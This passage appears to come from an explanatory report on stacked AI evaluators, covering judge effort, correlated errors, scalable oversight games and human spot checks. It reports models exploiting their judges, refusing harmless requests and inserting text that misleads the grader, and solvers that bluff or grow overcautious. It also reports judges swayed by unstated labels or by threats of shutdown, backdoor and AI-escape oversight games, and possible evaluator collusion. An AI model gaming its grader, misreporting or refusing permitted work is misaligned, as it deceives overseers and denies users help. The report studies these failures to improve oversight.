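These results are theorems about rational graders and are not backed by experiments. They assume that questions have objective answers, that graders do not collude, and that mistakes at one level are independent of mistakes at the next. Models trained on similar data may not satisfy the last assumption. Developers can still train a stack of models in the order the proof follows. Shao and colleagues did so in part when they trained a meta-verifier on the mathematicians' ratings, used it to improve the verifier, and used the verifier to train the generator.

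### Whether more effort makes a better judge

Whether effort reduces a model judge's errors depends on the task, whereas De Alfaro and colleagues assume that it always does. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same models as judges with and without written reasoning on three collections of paired answers. Reasoning helped most with mathematics and programming, where a judge has to check steps. On questions of safety and general knowledge, it helped little and sometimes made judgments worse, in some cases because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

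Other comparisons are similarly mixed. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which uses versions of GPT-5.6 to judge models that operate computers, finds that more reasoning generally improves the verdicts. A smaller model that does more reasoning often beats a larger one that does less, at lower cost. But a little reasoning is sometimes worse than none, and two of the judges get worse at assessing whether a step is feasible as they reason more. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing the written explanation made weaker judges much less consistent on hard cases, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly.

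A developer can count an AI judge's tokens, and so knows more about its effort than most owners know about their supervisors', but can't tell from the count whether the judge's reasoning led to its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached false labels to answers and then swapped them. Judges favoured answers labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled 1950, and answers attributed to a person over those attributed to a model or to nobody. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also recorded whether judges mentioned such labels in their explanations, and found that verdicts often rested on reasons the explanations left out.

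A judge that relies on a label is like Rahman's Bob, who could report on the till without opening it. A higher-level judge that reads only the explanation may find nothing wrong with it, so it has to judge the answer afresh or, like Ann, plant cases whose correct verdict it already knows. The expert notes in *AdvancedMathBench* serve that purpose.

### Pleasing the judge above

Liu and colleagues' main experiment had three levels. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of good judgment and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then used the smaller judges to train models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to answer users' requests, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

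When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning, the models trained on those scores learned to exploit the judges. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the large judge first rose and then fell. Increasing the judge's size delayed the exploitation but did not prevent it.

When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, scores rose with both judges. But the experimenters read more than 100 answers from one of the trained models and found that it was refusing harmless requests and adding text that misled the judge into approving. The large judge approved too, even after the experimenters rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. A developer who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the stack was working. The model, which has only 8 billion parameters, also scored 89.6 percent on the creative-writing part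 of a public test judged by GPT-4.1, ahead of several leading models from the previous year.

A firm might judge a supervisor by its team's output. By that measure, the reasoning judge would have received top marks, because the model it had trained was scoring well with the level above. The deception did not require collusion. Training reinforced whatever scored well, so there was no bribe for the developer to outbid.

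The defence is to examine the work itself. Liu and colleagues found the problem by reading the answers. Even a small random sample would have revealed it, since the model used the same trick in all the answers they read.

### Habits instead of calculations

An employee works this week because someone might check him this week, but a model doesn't need to weigh the chance of being checked. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive towards a behaviour only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

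Incentives affect a model only during training. Checks on a finished model can catch its mistakes, but they don't improve its diligence unless the developer uses the results for further training. However, diligence learned in training can persist when nobody is checking. If a developer audits a million judgments while training a judge that then makes a billion more, she has checked about one in a thousand. A firm that checked its employees' work that rarely would have to pay them 1,000 times the cost of their effort.

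While training continues, the levels can still undermine each other as they do in a firm. Agarwal and colleagues model a solver that gains from bluffing and an auditor that earns a reward for catching it but loses some reward with each check. Suppose a bluff adds 1 to the solver's reward and getting caught subtracts 5, while a catch adds 5 to the auditor's reward and each check subtracts 0.5. In equilibrium, the auditor checks one answer in five and the solver bluffs one time in ten. If the developer doubles the solver's penalty to 10, the auditor checks only one answer in ten, and the solver bluffs as often as before.

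Training may not settle at that equilibrium, so a program kept adjusting the rewards. In an experiment with a programming model of 7 billion parameters, wrong answers fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent of all responses, but stayed near 60 percent when the rewards were fixed. Each version was run only once. On a new set of problems, the adaptively trained solver again gave far fewer wrong answers, but it declined so many that it solved fewer overall than a version with fixed rewards. The solver kept the caution it had learned, whereas an employee might have noticed that the problems had changed and adjusted.

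A developer can also give the auditor a reward that doesn't depend on how often the solver bluffs. Shao and colleagues reward their verifier for matching a known score, whether the proof is good or bad. As long as the training set contains enough flawed proofs, looking for errors still raises the verifier's reward, however good the generator becomes.

Out of habit, models can also respond to things that should make no difference. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge whether 1,520 responses were safe, sometimes adding a sentence about what would happen to the model that wrote them. The supervisor in an economist's model would have ignored these outcomes because none of them affected the judge. Gupta and colleagues expected the judges to be more lenient if low scores meant retraining or shutdown, and stricter if high scores meant release to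 millions of users.

On one set of prompts, HarmBench, all three judges became more lenient on average under all three warnings, including the one where they should have been strict. The largest change was in a judge that flagged 33.1 percent of the subtly harmful responses as unsafe before reading that high scores would lead to wide release, and 23.3 percent after. The pattern was much weaker on a second set, WildGuard, where only one judge became more lenient on average under all three warnings.

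Gupta and colleagues suggest that training left the judges with a general tendency to avoid conflict. If so, raising the stakes would be the wrong way to make them careful. A keyword search of 4,560 reasoning traces from one judge found no mention of the consequences, so a higher-level evaluator that read only the reasoning would not have known why the verdicts had changed. The developer can easily avoid this problem by not telling the judge how its verdict will be used.

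## Errors and shared blind spots in stacked AI evaluators

Even an AI evaluator that works as hard as its developer wants can be wrong. Whether its mistakes limit how many levels a stack can have depends on how the level above uses its verdicts.

### Passing verdicts up or checking samples

A developer can use a stack of evaluators to pass a verdict upwards. The first evaluator reads the work and reports whether it is sound. Each later evaluator reads only the previous report and writes its own, and a person reads the last one. Suppose the first evaluator has a 5 percent chance of giving the wrong verdict, and each later one has a 5 percent chance of reversing the verdict it receives. Each level then multiplies the verdict's advantage over a coin toss by 0.9, much as managers' effort multiplies in Qian's model.

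Alternatively, each level can check a sample of the work below it. People correct some verdicts from the evaluators directly under them, and the developer trains those evaluators on the corrections. Those evaluators then correct a sample from the next level down, and the process repeats. Every evaluator reads the work directly, so its verdict doesn't pass through anyone else, though it does depend on the corrections used to train it. Suppose each level makes its own errors 5 percent of the time and also picks up half of the errors in its corrections, because scattered mistakes partly average out in training.

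| Levels of evaluators | Wrong verdicts if each level relies on the one below | Wrong verdicts at the bottom if each level trains the one below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 32.6% | 10.0% |

In the last column, the error rate never exceeds 10 percent, so Calvo and Wellisz's copying argument applies and the developer can add levels without limit.

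The result depends on evaluators picking up only part of the errors above them. If they picked up every error, each level would add about 5 percentage points and the stack's useful depth would again be limited. That could happen if the corrections were all wrong in the same way, because evaluators would then learn the mistake in training instead of averaging it out.

Relying on verdicts is riskier than their accuracy suggests, because a verdict can be right for the wrong reason, and a level that sees only the verdicts can't detect this. In *AdvancedMathBench*, requiring verifiers to give the right reason as well as the right verdict lowered the average share of flawed proofs counted as correctly rejected by 12.3 percentage points. The model gpt-oss-120b accepted over 95 percent of the valid proofs but rejected only 32 percent of the flawed ones for the right reason. Even the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro,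 did so for only 55.8 percent.

### Overseeing a stronger model in steps

In a firm, a supervisor is usually at least as able as the people he supervises. Developers have a harder task because the model they want to check is more capable than anything they already trust. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how often a weaker overseer succeeds and whether overseeing in several smaller steps helps.

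They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. They measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player that leads by 400 points should win ten games for every one it loses. They measured general capability with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two answers.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Effect of greater capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
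|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the secret killer among them | Helps both sides, but overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must choose between two debaters' answers | Helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot code that makes a program fail on one chosen input | Helps the attacker more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Helps the overseer but hardly helps the AI | 9.4% |

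The last column assumes that the developer uses the best number of steps. Debate looks much better than the other games partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50 percent of the time. These figures are extrapolations, since the models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377 and no two were 400 points apart.

In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked. They were no better than weaker attackers at hiding working backdoors, so the result is less alarming than it looks.

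To oversee a much stronger model in steps, a trusted model first checks one that is slightly stronger. If the check succeeds, the developer trusts the checked model and uses it to oversee the next, and so on up to the target. Every step must succeed, because a bad model that gets through would become the next overseer. In the simplest version, where a point of general capability is worth a point in the game to both sides, the chance of success with n steps is

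Chance of success = 1/(1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400))^n

G is the total capability gap, and A is the overseer's lead over an equally capable opponent in the game. The table shows the formula's results for a gap of 800 points.

| Steps | Success if the overseer's lead is 800 | Lead of 400 | No lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 82.6% | 25.0% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 88.3% | 33.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 85.4% | 23.0% | under 0.1% |
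| 20 | 77.9% | 9.3% | under 0.1% |

More steps make each gap smaller but add more chances to fail. The model includes no other penalty for adding steps, so this trade-off alone makes the best number finite. Engels and colleagues show that when the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number approaches one step for every 174 points of the total gap. If the overseer has no lead over an equally capable opponent, a single step is best.

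When they applied the model to their own games, the best number of steps rose with the gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps, and one step was best otherwise.

There may be no limit to how far a developer can go by adding steps, even if the best number of steps for any one target is finite. Suppose each overseer has a 300-point lead over the model it checks, so it succeeds 85 percent of the time. Ten such steps would all succeed only 19 percent of the time, and the chance would keep falling towards zero as steps were added, as output does in Williamson's model. But if the lead grew by 100 points at each step, the later steps would add almost no risk, and the chance that every step succeeded would never fall below about 68 percent, however many steps there were.

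Engels and colleagues found that in three of the four games, overseers gained more from capability than their opponents did, so the overseers' lead could grow. But the researchers expect skill at any game to level off eventually. The lead would then stop growing, and each further step would carry about the same risk as the last.

Their estimates multiply success rates from separate games as though the steps were independent. There is little follow-up work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the model but describes its own method as complementary, since it adds safeguards when a system is in use. No published study appears to have run the nested process through several real steps. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

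### Collusion without a bribe

When two models share a blind spot, both miss the same problem and the level above receives a report that doesn't mention it, much as it would from a corrupt supervisor. Rewards and penalties can deter bribes, but they don't work on a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a right one.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average pair did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. People's errors would probably also match more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But whatever the reason two models share an error, a developer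 who uses one to check the other will miss it.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models. The effect of accuracy remained after they adjusted for company and, where known, underlying architecture. A developer who replaces weak judges with strong ones may therefore get judges that make fewer errors, but whose remaining errors are more alike.

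Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They compare how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

Similarity = (actual agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

In a simple version for yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent of questions if their errors were independent. If they instead agree on 91 percent, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

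Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. This was partly because better models also resembled the judges more, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was right 51 percent of the time.

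Similarity between models reduces what one can learn from another, as well as how well one can catch another's errors. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. On average, the larger model's accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, and it gained more on tasks where the two models initially made different mistakes.

### How little an extra judge adds

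The newest measurements show that strong models still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three judges from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of answers from a public test. The judges were right 92 percent of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

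At those rates, when one judge is wrong about an answer, another is also wrong about it roughly 60 percent of the time. So a judge that is right 92 percent of the time overall catches only about 40 percent of another's mistakes.

A standard formula converts correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

Equivalent independent judges = n/(1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

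For the three judges, this gives 1.41. As n grows, the figure approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.56 even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families. Each judge had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that figure above about 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge and about 94 percent expected from independent judges with the same individual error rates. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

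In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges that gave marks on a scale agreed with each other more than with the reference marks on all seven collections where the paper compared the two. A developer who rated these judges by their agreement with each other would have overrated them on all seven.

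These studies put judges side by side, but overlapping errors also weaken a stack. Suppose a stack of judges checks 10,000 flawed answers, and each judge alone would miss 10 percent of the flaws. Every level checks every answer it receives and passes on only those whose flaws it misses. If the misses are independent, each level removes 90 percent of the remaining flaws. If instead half of each judge's misses come from a blind spot they all share, the correlation between their errors is 0.47, slightly below what Hossain and colleagues measured for the three strong judges.

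| Levels | Flaws missed if errors are independent | Flaws missed with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 526 |
| 3 | 10 | 501 |
| 4 | 1 | 500 |

With the blind spot, the third level catches 25 flaws and the fourth catches one. Adding levels after the first two or three is therefore pointless, but it doesn't make the result worse. Shared errors stop the error rate from falling below a certain point, whereas the errors in Qian's and Williamson's models multiply and push output towards zero.

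Shared errors do more damage when each level trains the next, because the evaluators then fully inherit the mistakes of the level above. A mistake shared by the people and models at the top could spread through the whole stack, and every level would report that the one below was doing well.

### Experiments with extra levels

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* reports the fullest experiment on depth. A critic reads two answers to a question and gives its own answer. A second-order critic then reads two such critiques and the original answers, and a third-order critic reads the answers and critiques from all earlier stages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each stage.

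| Who judges whom | First answer | Critique | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people, mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| People judging people, English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| People judging Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| People judging Qwen2.5-72B, English | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Gemma2-9B judging itself, mathematics | 22.8 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 27.3 |
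| Gemma2-9B judging itself, TruthfulQA | 24.7 | 40.0 | 34.7 | 37.3 |

When people judged people, accuracy rose at every level. The extra work that went into the higher levels does not fully explain the rise, because a majority vote among people's first answers, with the same total effort as the third-order critique, reached only 85.9 percent in mathematics and 57.0 percent in English.

When people judged AI models, the critique was much better than their own unaided answers, but further levels had mixed effects. Third-order critics did worse than second-order ones in three of four settings, including both with a smaller Qwen model. These drops were one to three questions out of 64, so they could easily be due to chance.

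Models gained least from judging themselves. Their scores in the table cover only questions they had mostly answered wrongly. This exaggerates the improvement, because some of those wrong answers were due to chance. Over all questions, critiques at any level improved little, if at all, on the first answers.

The same experiment suggests why. Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer at least 97 percent of the time when both inputs from the level below were correct, but less than 2 percent of the time at every level when both were wrong. A level that mostly follows its inputs can't correct a mistake that both contain. Since all the inputs came from the same model, such mistakes were probably common.

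Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, compared one level of evaluation with two. They had six models judge up to 534 labelled items, using three prompts, and then asked each model to review and correct its own verdicts. Scores fell for nearly every combination of model and prompt, by about 0.01 for GPT-4o, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and by more for the smallest models. A second level that is a copy of the first costs more to run and doesn't improve the verdicts, as the correlations would suggest.

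A medical system whose levels differ had better results. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) arranged models in three tiers that play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist, with lower tiers passing hard or risky cases upwards. The tiers improved safety scores by more than 3.2 percent over single-tier versions. Removing the lowest tier reduced the scores most, and putting the most capable models in the lower tiers worked best. In Qian's model, by contrast, the owner buys the most effort at the top. In the medical system, though, the specialists can't correct a mistake in a case that never reaches them.

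*Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) varies the number of rounds of self-critique when models propose scientific hypotheses. Introducing critique accounted for most of the change in the hypotheses, and later rounds added little. The experiment does not show whether the changes improved the hypotheses.

These experiments show that one round of checking is often worthwhile, and that further rounds by the same model add little. None of them goes beyond three levels of critics, and none tests the arrangement most like Calvo and Wellisz's firm, where each level checks a random sample of the work of the level below and trains that level on the corrections.

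### Whether different models help

Using models from different companies isn't enough to avoid shared blind spots. In Hossain and colleagues' main comparison, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini.

Combining strong models with much weaker ones helped. The errors of a leading model and a small open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83, and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. The three judges from GPT, Claude and Grok did better on their own than all eleven together, reaching 93.3 percent, because the small models were right only about two thirds of the time.

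A weak but different model may be more useful for flagging possible errors than for voting on verdicts. The rough calculation below applies those averages to a hypothetical leading judge that gives 100 verdicts, 8 of them wrong.

| Second judge | Verdicts it disputes | Real mistakes among them |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 6 to 7 | 3 |
| A small open model | 35 | 4 to 5 |

The small model catches more mistakes, even though it is wrong four times as often, because its errors rarely coincide with the leading judge's. But most of its objections are false alarms, so someone has to decide which ones are right. A third model with the same blind spot as the leading judge will dismiss the valid objections along with the false ones. Diversity therefore works best when a person or another reliable check settles the disputes.

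SynthAVE gives some support for using several model families. Its panel did better than any single judge, and adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that different models also make better teachers. But if models' errors keep getting more alike as the models become more capable, developers will have more trouble finding strong judges that are also different.

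### People at the bottom of the stack

A person who reads the work directly doesn't depend on the levels in between. Suppose a shared blind spot lets flaws into 5 percent of the answers that a stack approves. A person who reads 60 approved answers at random has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one flawed answer. That chance is the same however many levels the stack has, and whether it approves a thousand answers or a billion. Random monitoring gives the owner in Calvo and Wellisz's model the same advantage, though at the top of the hierarchy rather than the bottom.

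Rare flaws are much harder to find this way. If the blind spot affects one answer in 10,000, the person must read about 30,000 to have the same chance. The method also fails if the person can't recognise the flaw, which is likely for work that developers gave to AI evaluators because it was too hard for people. Even then, people may help because they make different mistakes from the models. Kohli's measure of independence was 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models.

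Human checks can also show how to use the models' verdicts. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate which judges make the same mistakes. But Kohli cites a theorem by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no better than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the amount of trusted data needed by more than half.

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that judge other judges, concludes that extra layers have limited value because the models share biases, and that human judgment remains essential. Feedback from clinicians raised the tiered medical system's triage accuracy from 40 to 60 percent, a much larger gain than the tiers had produced.

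Developers don't always make such checks. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examines 90 studies of AI systems that improve themselves. In 45 of them, the researchers claim that gains build up over successive rounds. Only 7 of the 45 report both the scores used during development and separate audit scores for the same rounds. Comparing the two would show whether a system was only getting better at earning high scores from its judge.

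### Work that a program can check

Some tasks don't need a stack of judges. If a mathematician states a theorem in a formal language, a short program can check every step of a proof, and it stays just as reliable however many proofs it checks. *Grading the Graders* (2026) argues that a chain of judges needs to end in something other than another judge, such as a deterministic program, a definition or an agreed standard. A developer who can put such a check at the bottom avoids both multiplying errors and shared blind spots, whatever the models above it output.

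The check covers only what someone specified, though. In the Backdoor Code game, every successful backdoor passed the program's original tests and still gave a wrong answer on an input the attacker chose. A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and a person or another model has to decide whether the statement means what the mathematician intended. *Grading the Graders* gives that job to people, who set the specification and audit the checker.

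Evaluators might also collude to deceive the judge above them, which would be harder to catch than an honest mistake they share.
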